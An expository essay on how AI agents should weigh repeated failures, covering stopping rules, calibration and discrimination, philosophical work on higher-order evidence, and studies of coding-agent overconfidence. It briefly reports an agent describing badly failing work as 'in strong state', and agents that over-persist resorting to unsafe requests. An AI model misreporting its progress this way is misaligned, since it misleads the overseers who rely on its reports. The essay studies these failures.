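# When mounting evidence of failure should make an AI agent stop trusting its own judgment

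## The problem: when an agent's failures should count against its own judgment

An AI agent that keeps failing at a task has to decide how much longer to trust its own judgment. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers a working definition of an *agent* as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Most agents today pair a language model with a *harness*, ordinary software that carries out the model's actions, returns the results, limits time and money, and can stop the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "agent" to mean the model and harness together. That usage fits here because either one can end a run.

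Suppose a coding agent has to fix a billing program that prints the wrong date on some invoices. The agent reads the code, concludes that the fault is in the function that converts time zones, rewrites part of that function and runs the tests, which fail. It writes a second patch to the same function, then a third, and the tests still fail. The agent can explain each failure by a small mistake in that patch, such as a typo or a forgotten special case, but it may also have been wrong to blame the time-zone function in the first place.

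This example uses invented success rates. If the diagnosis is right, each attempt succeeds 60% of the time, and the rest fail because of mistakes in the patch. If the diagnosis is wrong, an attempt still succeeds 20% of the time, because the rewrite can remove the real fault by chance. An attempt can therefore fail either way, but failure is twice as likely if the diagnosis is wrong.

### Four responses

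After a failed attempt, the agent can *persist* by patching the time-zone function again. It can *change strategy* by dropping the diagnosis and looking for the fault elsewhere, such as in the template that lays out the invoice. It can *defer* by passing the decision to a human or another overseer and following the answer. Or it can *halt* by stopping work on the task and reporting what state things are in.

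Deferring and halting both usually end in a message to a person, but deferring also needs someone who will reply and who knows something the agent doesn't. There may be no such person at three in the morning, or when nobody on the team understands the program any more. The agent can halt without anyone's help, but the invoices stay wrong. Anthropic counts stops that the agent initiates as a kind of oversight, alongside permission systems and human supervision.

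Sometimes the error message is enough to determine what the agent should do next. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) sorts tool-call errors by what the agent can do about them. If an error is fixable, the message shows which value to change, and the agent should correct it and call the tool again. If an error is unrecoverable, such as a denial of permission, the agent cannot fix it and should stop calling the tool and tell the user. An ambiguous error, such as a missing file, has no single correct response, and the agent may need to try another path, run another command or report the problem. The failed tests in the billing case are ambiguous because they show that the patch did not work but not why.

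### Two errors, and why no rule removes both

An agent can stop too soon or too late. A *false alarm* is stopping or deferring when the agent would have succeeded with its remaining budget. A *missed failure* is continuing when the agent was going to fail. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe the extremes for an agent whose search tool has begun to return irrelevant text. If the agent leaves at the first useless result, it loses every source that was about to recover, and if it never leaves, it uses its full budget on sources that don't recover.

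The billing agent faces the same choice. If it quits at its first failure, it gives up on 40 of every 100 bugs it has diagnosed correctly, including 24 that a second attempt would have fixed. If it never quits, it uses up all its resources on each bug that lies in code it has no permission to edit, where no patch of its own will ever work. A rule between these extremes only trades one kind of error for the other. If the agent quits after three failures, it still abandons about 6% of its correct diagnoses, and it makes three attempts at every hopeless task.

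Any stopping rule can use only the record of past attempts, and the same record can arise whether the agent's diagnosis is right or wrong. The rule prescribes the same action in both cases, so it is mistaken in one of them. Better evidence reduces both the risk of abandoning a right diagnosis and the risk of persisting with a wrong one. For example, a log line that shows whether the date is already wrong when it reaches the time-zone function may be more informative than five more patches. An observation that could occur under only one of the hypotheses removes the conflict altogether, which is why a refusal of permission is much easier to handle than a failed test.

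There is some disagreement about what should count as an error. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which studies coding agents whose environment breaks during a repair, names two errors, *over-persistence* and *premature handoff*, and defines both partly by the evidence the agent has. An agent over-persists if it already has sufficient evidence of a lasting obstacle but still makes fruitless calls, runs out its allotted steps or resorts to unsafe requests. (Unsafe requests are included because an agent that has run out of legitimate moves and won't stop may try unsafe ones.) It hands off prematurely if it stops before it has that evidence, or if it abandons a fault it could still have repaired.

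Scoring an agent's decision to quit by the evidence it had can give a different result from scoring it by the outcome. An agent that quits after one failure on a bug it could never have fixed commits no false alarm, even though it had almost no grounds for quitting. Quitting after ten failures is a false alarm if the eleventh patch would have worked, but the agent's reasoning may still have been sound. False alarms are also harder to spot than missed failures. A missed failure leaves a bill and a long log, but after a stop nobody learns what the next attempt would have done unless someone resumes the run.

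### What one failure is worth

A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. If a patch has an 80% chance of failing when the diagnosis is wrong and a 40% chance when it is right, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of "wrong". *Bayesian updating* multiplies the prior odds, which express what the agent believed beforehand, by this ratio. An agent that began 80% sure of its diagnosis put the odds that the diagnosis was wrong at 1 to 4. One failure changes those odds to 2 to 4, which leaves the agent about 67% sure.

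So one failure should lower the agent's confidence in its judgment a little, and more failures should lower it further, provided the attempts differ substantially. If a patch differs from the last one only by a comma, its failure gives the agent almost no new evidence.

The calculation needs a starting confidence, and in practice the agent often has to supply its own. How far anyone can rely on that confidence depends on its calibration and its discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the stated thing happens. An agent that gives itself a 70% chance on each of ten tasks and solves seven is perfectly calibrated over those ten, but its estimates don't show which three it would fail. *Discrimination* is how well the agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, whatever the average level of that confidence. An agent that states 90% on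 the three tasks it solves and 80% on the seven it fails discriminates perfectly but is far too confident.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measures both calibration and discrimination in coding agents. One of its measures of calibration is the average stated probability minus the actual success rate. For discrimination, it uses the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

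Poor discrimination does more harm than poor calibration when deciding whether an agent should stop. Anyone with the overconfident agent's *track record*, the recorded outcomes of its past attempts, can correct for its bias by stopping it whenever it states a confidence below 85%. No threshold works for the agent that always states 70%, because it gives hopeless and easy tasks the same number.

*Regret* puts false alarms and missed failures on one scale. It is the gap between what an agent earned and what a reference policy would have earned. The reference can be the best possible policy or the policy of a *mentor*, an overseer the agent can ask what to do in its current situation. If the agent fixes 61 bugs out of 100 and its mentor would have fixed 70 with the same budget, the agent's regret relative to the mentor is 9 bugs. A bug the agent abandoned too early counts the same as one it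 never reached because it had spent its budget on a hopeless bug. The choice of reference matters because an agent can have low regret relative to a poor mentor and still perform badly.

### A tool, a strategy or the agent's own judgment

The failures may also have nothing to do with the agent's diagnosis. If the test runner is loading an old copy of the billing program, every patch will fail, good or bad. Anthropic similarly warns people who write tests for agents that when a frontier model fails a task on every one of many trials, the task is usually broken. For instance, the task may ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests look in one particular place.

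An agent can resolve doubt about a tool fairly easily by giving it an input whose correct result the agent already knows. For example, if a test that should always pass fails, the test runner is broken. Doubt about a strategy is harder to resolve, because the agent has to judge whether its own diagnosis or a rival one better explains the failures.

The agent also has to count failures differently in each case. Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent with a doubtful source should track the current run of useless results and ignore the total, because a source can recover, which resets the run to zero. A wrong diagnosis doesn't become right over time. If the time-zone function is sound today, it was sound yesterday, so every real attempt to repair it belongs in the count. When the agent doubts its own judgment, it has to consider a still longer record that includes earlier diagnoses and last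 week's bugs.

Suppose the billing agent gives up on the time-zone function and blames the template, then the database. It is confident in each diagnosis, and each fix fails. Each diagnosis may have been a reasonable guess on its own, but together the failures suggest that the agent is bad at diagnosing this program. A fourth diagnosis is then a poor remedy, because the agent would be relying on the same judgment.

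An agent also uses its judgment to interpret evidence of its own failures. It has to decide whether a failed test counts against its diagnosis or was a fluke, estimate how often a sound diagnosis should fail, and write the progress report that a supervisor might rely on. Doubts about its judgment are therefore harder to investigate than doubts about its test runner, because the agent has to investigate them with the same judgment it suspects.

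A second opinion may not help either. Kaddour and colleagues open with an example in which an engineer wants an error in an authentication service fixed. Before the work starts, one agent estimates a 72% chance of success. A second agent watches the work in progress, remarks that the diagnosis is correct, and estimates 78%. A third reviews the finished patch and estimates 92%, and a fourth, instructed to be adversarial in its review, estimates 85%. The patch fails. In the paper's design, the assessors run on the same model as the agent that writes the patch, so the four estimates were hardly independent.

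A person who looks at the failures afresh is a better check, and so is a crude harness that counts failed test runs regardless of why they failed.

### Why the question matters now

Often nobody is in a position to notice that an agent keeps failing. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, with no researcher steering them. Two months earlier, Anthropic had published another such proof, which took dozens of agents 11 days under a researcher's direction. In the later run, a classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed every action offline. But these safety controls were meant to contain the agents, not to catch safe but useless work such as a tenth failed attempt at the same lemma.

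The harness in that run sent the agent in charge 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going. This was sound advice for the task. A proof of the theorem already existed, the agents started with 47 lemmas from it, and the proof language Lean checks every step, so no agent could believe for long in a proof that didn't work. The billing agent, however, can't be sure that its current approach can lead to a fix. Such encouragement reduces false alarms, but it makes missed failures more likely if the agent is on the wrong track.

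In a large team, the evidence of failure is also spread across many agents. If forty agents each try a lemma once and fail, none of them has seen a run of failures, and nobody can see the pattern until someone adds up the attempts. The earlier Fermat project had a similar problem, according to Martin. Its first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project, which a platform with a shared graph of open and finished statements later tracked for them. The team of 1,000 instead had a common database where agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work, but they were not required to log failed attempts.

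## Can a doubtful judgment assess the evidence against itself?

Philosophers have worked on this problem for about twenty years, mostly with human thinkers in mind. They distinguish *first-order evidence*, which bears directly on a question, from *higher-order evidence*, which bears on how reliable one's own reasoning about the question is. For the billing agent, a log line is first-order evidence about the fault, and a list of its earlier wrong diagnoses is higher-order evidence.

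The standard case goes back to unpublished work by the philosopher Adam Elga. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022), Aisha is flying a small unpressurized plane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges and maps support either a yes or a no to a degree of 99%. She concludes that she has enough, and the gauges and maps do support that answer. Then she notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning but leaves the person feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots get such calculations right only half the time at that altitude. Rechecking her calculation won't help much, because it would seem right to her even if it were wrong.

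A pilot's altitude doesn't change how much fuel is in the tank, so it is odd that it should affect what she believes about the fuel. Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) explains this with a puzzle about a bull called Ferdinand. Someone learns that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and confidently concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. Experimenters then reveal that the person's coffee contained a drug that makes most people fail such puzzles without noticing. The person should now be much less sure, even though the conclusion follows logically. A friend who knows about the drug but didn't drink the coffee has no reason to doubt the same answer. Higher-order evidence often depends in this way on who is doing the reasoning.

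### Matching confidence to the record

*Calibrationism* is the view that people's confidence in a conclusion should match how reliable they would expect their reasoning to be in those circumstances. In *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, White (2009) asks whether people should treat their own beliefs as they treat another person's, as readings from a more or less accurate instrument. White formulates the calibrationist rule but does not quite endorse it.

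Suppose an agent says it is 95% sure of a diagnosis, but such diagnoses have been right only 60% of the time. On the calibrationist view, it should be 60% sure. With the likelihood ratio of 2 from the earlier example, an agent that starts at 95% needs five failed patches before it thinks its diagnosis is more likely wrong than right, while an agent that starts at 60% needs one.

If the agent is unsure how reliable it is, it can average the possibilities. A 75% chance of being right 70% of the time and a 25% chance of being right 30% of the time also give it a 60% chance of being right overall.

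It matters what the record measures. In the example, 60% is the share of the agent's conclusions that proved right, so it already reflects how common right answers were. Other records give the chance that an instrument reads correctly, whatever the truth is. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* sets out the calculation for this case. If *p* is the confidence in a claim before the reading and *r* is the chance of a correct reading, then a reading in favor of the claim should change that confidence to

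*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)).

With *p* at 50% and *r* at 60%, the result is 60%. If the time-zone function was one of five equally likely possible causes, *p* is 20% and the result is about 27%. If *r* is 50%, the reading changes nothing and the agent should go back to what it believed before it started reasoning.

Most calibrationists also adopt a principle called *Independence*, which bars Aisha from relying on the reasoning that is in doubt when she estimates her own reliability. Without it, she could argue that the gauges show she has enough fuel, that she concluded the same, and that she must therefore be immune to hypoxia. Elga's *equal weight view* of disagreement includes such a principle. When an adviser disagrees with someone, that person should estimate their chance of being right as they would have before thinking the question through, but taking into account the circumstances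 of the disagreement, such as how much coffee each of them has had.

### The case for trusting correct reasoning

Aisha's gauge readings still support the same answer after she checks her altitude and learns about the risk of hypoxia. If they logically entailed that she has enough fuel, they still do. In that case, a calibrationist is telling her to doubt something her evidence proves.

Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, argues that there is no good way to accommodate this. A correct rule of reasoning requires Aisha to believe that the fuel will suffice, and another supposedly correct rule requires her to suspend judgment because she may be impaired. One might replace both with a single "Über-rule" that gives the right response to every possible situation. But Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that anyone could state such a rule in finite terms, since an agent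 could get evidence that it had misapplied any exception written into it. Alternatively, one might rank the rules so that the one about impairment wins. But evidence can cast doubt on the ranking too, so either every ranking needs another above it, or there is some rule that no evidence can defeat. If some rules are immune to doubt, it is hard to say why the ordinary rules of logic aren't among them.

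Christensen is willing to accept that Aisha faces a dilemma where she falls short of some rational ideal whatever she does, but thinks lowering her confidence is still her best option. Lasonen-Aarnio replies that calling one option best reintroduces a ranking of the options. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can be perfectly rational even when one has strong evidence that it isn't.

Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, defends correct reasoning from a different starting point, the widely shared view that *akrasia* is irrational. Akrasia here means holding a belief while also believing that rationality forbids it. Suppose that rationality requires Aisha to believe the fuel will suffice, and that misleading evidence could make it rational for her to think this belief is forbidden. She would then be akratic if she kept the belief and would violate the requirement if she dropped it.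 To avoid leaving her with no rational option, Titelbaum concludes that mistakes about what rationality requires are always failures of rationality, even when misleading evidence supports them. It follows that when two equally informed people disagree, whichever of them judged the evidence correctly should not revise that judgment.

Claire Field's *It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017) rejects that conclusion. People can be rationally mistaken about any other subject, so it would be strange if rationality were the one exception. But anyone who agrees with Field has to give up something else, such as the ban on akrasia or the idea that rational requirements apply to everyone.

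Even if the critics are right about what makes a belief rational, their view is hard to use as advice. If a hundred pilots in Aisha's position all adopt the policy of keeping their answer provided they reasoned correctly, all hundred will think they did, and about fifty will be wrong. Lasonen-Aarnio accepts that a thinker who ignores such warnings is open to criticism, because ignoring them is a bad habit for getting at the truth. Deciding how an agent should behave over thousands of tasks means choosing a habit, and on that question the two camps disagree much less than it first appears.

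### Respecting both kinds of evidence

Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, look for a principle that gives weight to both the gauges and the warning. In their main example, an anesthesiologist named Anton correctly works out that a patient needs dose B. The hospital's chef then confesses to putting mushrooms in Anton's breakfast and says they leave doctors right only 60% of the time. The mushrooms were ordinary, but neither Anton nor the chef knows this. In the next room, Anna misreads the same medical evidence, settles on dose A and hears the same confession. White's rule lets Anton be 60% sure of B and Anna 60% sure of A, and treats both as fully rational, although only Anton read the evidence correctly.

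Sliwa and Horowitz propose *Evidential Calibration* instead. Like White's rule, it sets confidence by expected reliability, but it assigns that confidence to the answer the evidence really favors. Under this rule, Anton and Anna should both be 60% sure of B, so Anna has made a mistake.

They also argue against letting Anton stay confident of B while doubting that his evidence supports it. Suppose he calculates doses for many more patients and is confident of each one. He could then count every dose as correct and conclude that the mushrooms hadn't affected him. He would have credited himself with an excellent track record without checking any dose against anything but his own opinion. Under Evidential Calibration, he is only 60% sure of each dose, so he expects about 60% of them to be right and doesn't credit himself with that record.

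This is a better account of who has reasoned well, but it doesn't help Anna any more than White's rule does. To follow it, she would have to know which dose the evidence favors, which is what she has got wrong.

Miriam Schoenfield's distinction between the best plan to *follow* and the best plan to *make* helps explain why. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who needs to leave the house at 10:30 but always runs late should plan to leave at 10. Planning to leave at 10:30 would be better if the person carried out the plan perfectly, but it is the worse plan to make.

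Scoring the agent's confidence illustrates the same distinction. The score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. Suppose the evidence, read correctly, warrants 95% confidence. An agent that always read it correctly would score about 0.05 on average. The actual agent, which is 95% sure but right only 60% of the time, scores about 0.36. If it reports 60% instead, it scores 0.24. Trusting the evidence is therefore the best plan if the agent follows it correctly, but this agent does better if it plans to report 60%.

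Sophie Horowitz has objected that judging plans by their consequences allows plans that have nothing to do with evidence, such as eating a sandwich before reasoning. The best plan to make may also differ between thinkers, in which case it can't support a general theory of rational belief. Neither point is a strong objection to using the distinction to design an agent. A designer can adopt a plan that helps for reasons unrelated to evidence, and needs a plan only for the agent being designed.

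### When the record is worse than chance

Suppose an agent has been right on only 20% of yes-or-no questions. An outsider could use this record by believing the opposite of whatever the agent answers, and would be right 80% of the time if the pattern held. The agent can't do the same, because the record covers its beliefs before it began reversing them. If those were its first impressions, reversing them is a new procedure with no record. If they were its considered opinions, second thoughts included, then the reversed answer is another considered opinion with the same 20% chance of being right, which would give the agent a reason to reverse it again.

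Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish *unreliable* thinkers, who don't track the truth very well, from *anti-reliable* ones, who tend to get things wrong. They prove limits on how mistaken a thinker can reasonably believe itself to be. In a simple version, an agent that holds ten beliefs at 95% confidence gives each a 5% chance of being false, so it must expect half an error among the ten. If it comes to expect eight errors, it can't consistently keep 95% confidence in all ten beliefs. Egan and Elga argue that the only stable response to evidence of anti-reliability is to suspend judgment.

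This result assumes a coherent thinker who knows its own beliefs well. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, argues that real people don't fit this description and can sometimes become more rational by counting themselves as anti-experts. Someone who writes down a first answer, seals it and later reverses it mechanically may well do better than someone who tries to believe the opposite of whatever they believe. But this works only if the first answers keep coming from the same process, and a person who knows the reversal is coming may start to adjust for it.

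*How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Ignore Unwelcome Epistemic Company* points out that true anti-experts are very rare. Unreliable thinkers are common, and an observer can learn little from their judgments. The two are also easy to confuse. If the billing agent picks a culprit from five equally likely functions, random guessing would give it a 20% success rate. Rejecting its choice would then leave four other functions, each no more likely to be the culprit than the one it picked.

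### Reading the record also takes judgment

An agent whose judgment is in doubt has to use that same judgment to read its own record. Suppose 40 of its 100 diagnoses were wrong, so it should lower its confidence to 60%. If it excuses 16 of the failures as flukes, it counts 60 successes in 84 cases and reports a success rate of 71%. It could review its excuses, but it would have to judge that review too, and so on.

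The regress threatens even the calibrationist principle that evidence of unreliability should lower one's confidence. Suppose someone who accepts this principle gets evidence that they are unreliable about principles of this kind. The principle then seems to require them to doubt it. But once they drop it, they lose their reason for dropping it, and the cycle starts again. Elga exempts such principles from doubt. Christensen holds that a person should keep following the principle even while doubting it, and accepts that this involves a little akrasia.

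An agent that doubts all of its reasoning faces a similar difficulty, because it must also doubt the reasoning that leads from its bad record to suspending judgment. Elga has argued that an agent's doubts about its own reliability can only be local, because the agent must still trust some of its beliefs to conclude that the others are unreliable.

In practice, the regress matters much less when each check is simpler than the work it checks. Finding a fault in a billing program is hard, but counting failed test runs is easy. Suppose an agent's diagnoses are right 60% of the time, it reads a plain tally correctly 99% of the time, and after a misreading its diagnosis is no better than a coin toss. Its overall reliability is then 0.99 × 60% + 0.01 × 50%, or 59.9%, so the chance of misreading the tally makes little difference. The agent that excuses its own failures is worse off because it has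 replaced an easy count with sixteen new diagnoses.

### Rules fixed in advance and outside readers

A natural response is to decide before the doubtful reasoning starts. While still on the ground, Aisha might resolve that if she finds herself above a certain altitude without oxygen, she will descend and ask someone by radio to check her fuel, however sure she feels. To apply that rule, she only has to read an altimeter. She could still misread it or persuade herself that today is an exception, so a rule that doesn't depend on her at all is safer. For software agents, this is a reason to let the harness count failures and enforce the stop.

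Lasonen-Aarnio's argument against an Über-rule doesn't rule out a stopping rule. An Über-rule has to be right in every possible situation, but a stopping rule only has to do better on the whole than the agent's own judgment. Its designer accepts some false alarms in return for fewer missed failures. The agent may even be right to think that the rule is wrong this time. The rule still ends the regress for that run, because it determines what happens next without having to settle what the agent should believe.

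An outside reader helps because, as Christensen argued in the drug case, evidence that one person is impaired is no evidence against anyone else. A controller on the ground can check Aisha's fuel calculation without worrying about her oxygen. An imperfect outside reader can still help. Suppose the agent is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the outside reader is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the outside reader is right with probability 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or about 86%. That advantage can vanish if both tend to make the same mistakes, as copies of one model may.

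Someone still has to choose which past cases to judge the agent by. Suppose the billing agent has been right in 60 of 100 diagnoses overall (60%), 17 of 20 involving dates (85%), 3 of 10 on this program (30%), and 1 of 2 involving dates in this program (50%). Any of these percentages could be used as its expected reliability. The last group is most like the present case, but two cases are almost no evidence. If the agent chooses the group after it starts failing, it can usually find one in which it does well. A designer who chooses beforehand can at least test different groups on old runs and ask others to check the choice, although the designer's judgment is fallible too.

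Estimating the agent's reliability also requires deciding how much of its current reasoning to ignore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the estimate shouldn't ignore all of it, since the details can show that a particular kind of mistake is likely. If the billing agent's diagnosis depends on converting between time zones, and it has often got such conversions wrong, the estimate should take that into account. But the agent can't use the conversion itself as proof that it got the answer right this time.

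The choice is hardest when the agent has no track record. On one version of Independence, a thinker must lower its confidence unless it has good independent reason to trust itself. Christensen and Katia Vavova think this leads to general skepticism, and they prefer a version on which a thinker must lower its confidence only if it has good independent reason to think it is mistaken. An agent that followed the stricter version would hand over every unfamiliar task, while one that followed the more lenient version would start them all and begin to doubt itself only after a few failures.

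## How well language-model agents can tell that they are failing

An agent's doubts can help it decide when to stop only if they are stronger in runs that fail than in runs that succeed. Researchers check this by asking the agent for its probability of success, letting the run finish and grading the result. Most language models state probabilities that are far too high, and their confidence partway through a long task often predicts the outcome poorly.

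### Four signals and how they mislead

A coding agent gets its most direct evidence of success or failure from running its code. But tests cover only the cases that someone thought of, so a wrong patch can pass them. Even a proof checker confirms only the statement it is given. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a model work on open conjectures in geometric analysis. Two of its machine-checked solutions were valid only because the written version of the problem left out a condition.

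Agents can also explain away bad results. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research tasks, describes an agent that called its work "in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. Agents in these tests tended to blame poor interim results on settings or short training, and seldom questioned their approach. The billing agent does the same when it blames each failed patch on a typo.

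The second signal is the agent's stated probability of success. Researchers have studied this signal the most, and it is the easiest to get because any model will produce a number when prompted.

Token probabilities are a third signal. A language model writes in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one, so its uncertainty can be measured directly. But these probabilities measure how predictable the text was, and a wrong program can be very predictable. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) gives an example in which a model wrote two programs with similar confidence, one that correctly compares all pairs of elements in a list and one that compares only neighbors. Across four small code models, the best of 17 uncertainty measures, most of them based on token probabilities, scored only 0.60 to 0.70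 at telling correct programs from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance.

Training can reverse the relationship between an agent's token probabilities and its success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) found that token probabilities predicted success better than stated confidence did in an untrained 7-billion-parameter agent. After training, in two of the three test environments, the agent's token probabilities were highest in the runs that failed.

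A second model can score the agent's work. In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, Grotov and Malykh (2026) used a small open model to estimate how unlikely each token in a coding agent's output was. This needs no access to the agent's internals, which companies often keep closed. They compared several signals on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, using the older model Qwen3-Coder-480B as the agent. The agent's stated confidence scored 0.57, the average token probability of its latest output scored 0.68, and the second model scored 0.77 after they trained it to imitate the agent. A classifier with access to all of the agent's token probabilities did best, at 0.82.

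These scores measure how well each signal predicts whether the next piece of code will run without an error, which is much narrower than predicting whether the task will succeed. When Grotov and Malykh used the second model to block risky code, the error rate fell from 21% to 15%, but the share of tasks solved also fell, from 49% to 44%.

A second model can also be a bad judge. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) describes a task that a small model solved once in 32 attempts. When the small model reviewed those attempts, it judged 31 of them successful. A much stronger model, GLM-5.2, picked the one that worked. Over a whole benchmark, though, GLM-5.2 achieved only about half the improvement that perfect selection would have brought.

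### Predicted and actual success

Kaddour and colleagues tested stated confidence at every stage of a coding agent's work. They had three models attempt 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 107 lines across four files. A separate assessor running on the same model then estimated the chance of success.

Before the work began, the assessor could read the task and the code but not run anything. During the work, it saw the run so far at three checkpoints. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch, either to judge whether the patch was correct or to look for bugs. It never saw the final test results.

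| Time of estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex (solved 35%) | Gemini 3 Pro (solved 22%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (solved 27%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| 25% of steps | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| 50% of steps | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| 75% of steps | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Finished patch | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
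| Finished patch, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

*Average stated chance of success, with discrimination in brackets.*

All three models were far too confident about finished patches. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success and achieved 35%, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%. The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed runs were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful runs were below 30%.

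Favoritism toward a model's own work doesn't explain this overconfidence. In a smaller comparison, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches above Gemini's, and both were overconfident regardless of which model had written the patches.

The discrimination scores are much less certain than the finding of overconfidence, because each model had only 22 to 35 successes. For GPT, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. All three models discriminated slightly better before the work than when judging the finished patch. This difference would be surprising if real, because the models had less information before the work. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the assessor from how hard the task is, but the intervals are so wide that the difference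 could also be due to chance.

### Doubt in good runs and bad

The checkpoints matter most for deciding when to stop. As the work went on, the assessor's confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. This decline was a poor warning of failure because it was about as large in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Average confidence in the two groups stayed within five points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence fell slightly further in the successful runs, by 46 points against 38.

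One plausible reason is that even good long runs contain wrong turns and error messages. Claude's estimates fit this explanation. They averaged 17% when the assessor read the run at the last checkpoint but 61% when it read the finished patch, which shows none of those wrong turns or errors.

Calibration can improve while discrimination gets worse. Between the first and second checkpoints, Claude's average estimate went from 31 points too high to 10 points too high, but its discrimination fell from 0.62 to 0.52. Gemini was a partial exception, because its discrimination rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

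In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly in runs that would succeed and more slowly in runs that would fail, so they got better at telling the two apart at first, then became worse at it than when they started. Most of the OpenAI models became somewhat better at it as they worked.

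The two studies used different models and tasks, and one measured the worker's confidence while the other measured an observer's, so it is hard to say why confidence rose in one and fell in the other. But neither gives much reason to think a change in confidence during a run predicts how it will end.

### Why looking for bugs helps

Asking the reviewer to find bugs gave the best-calibrated estimates for finished patches with all three models. In one case, a reviewer gave an 85% chance of working to a one-line patch that added a field to a list, but the patch failed. A reviewer told to look for problems gave it 25%, after tracing the code that assembles the output and seeing that this code would still omit the field.

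Kaddour and colleagues measured calibration with *expected calibration error*, which groups the estimates of success into bands, compares the average estimate in each band with the actual success rate, and averages the gaps. Looking for bugs cut this error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at about twice the cost per review.

Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because lowering every estimate helps an assessor that is consistently overconfident. To check whether the bug-hunting instruction did more than that, Kaddour and colleagues compared how much confidence fell on good and bad patches. GPT's confidence fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, and it got no better at telling them apart. The instruction gave GPT no benefit beyond what a simple statistical correction could provide, since correcting its ordinary estimates reduced the calibration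 error to 0.01.

For the other two models, confidence fell more on bad patches than on good ones, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini and 16 against 8 for Claude. We would expect this pattern if the models had become better at telling bad patches from good ones, but neither difference is statistically significant.

An agent can have a low calibration error without being able to tell its successes from its failures, like the agent that always states 70%. Grotov and Malykh found that on one of their test sets, always predicting the average success rate gave a lower calibration error than their trained second model did, although the constant prediction carried no information about individual actions.

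### Hard tasks and failing attempts

An agent can distinguish failing runs from successful ones without noticing that anything is going wrong. If some tasks are easy and others are nearly impossible, recognizing which is which will produce a good score. Using the length of the run will also produce a good score if failed runs tend to go on longer. Hathidara found that a predictor using only the step number and the length of the output scored 0.79 to 0.86.

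Hathidara therefore also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. After training with a reward for accurate confidence, the 7-billion-parameter agent could identify from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at distinguishing failing attempts from successful ones at the same task. An agent can hand over a task after identifying it as too hard, but deciding whether to try another approach requires detecting whether the current attempt is failing.

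An agent may also need to recognize that a task is impossible for anyone, for example because the records it must recover never existed. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 how likely it was that each task in a set was possible. Its estimates separated possible from impossible tasks with a score of 0.89 on command-line work but only 0.63 on retail customer service.

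Timing also affects how well models can detect failure. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five open-weight models on long web research tasks and difficult exam questions. At the final step, the models' stated confidence distinguished success from failure well, with an average score of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the signals tested, including token probabilities, averaged above 0.60, and combining them didn't help.

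They attribute this to the way the agents search. On one benchmark, 87% of runs included at least one explicit change of direction, and the average run had more than eight. An agent's confidence in a line of search it is about to abandon has little bearing on its eventual answer. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 in the five steps before the last change of direction, and rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

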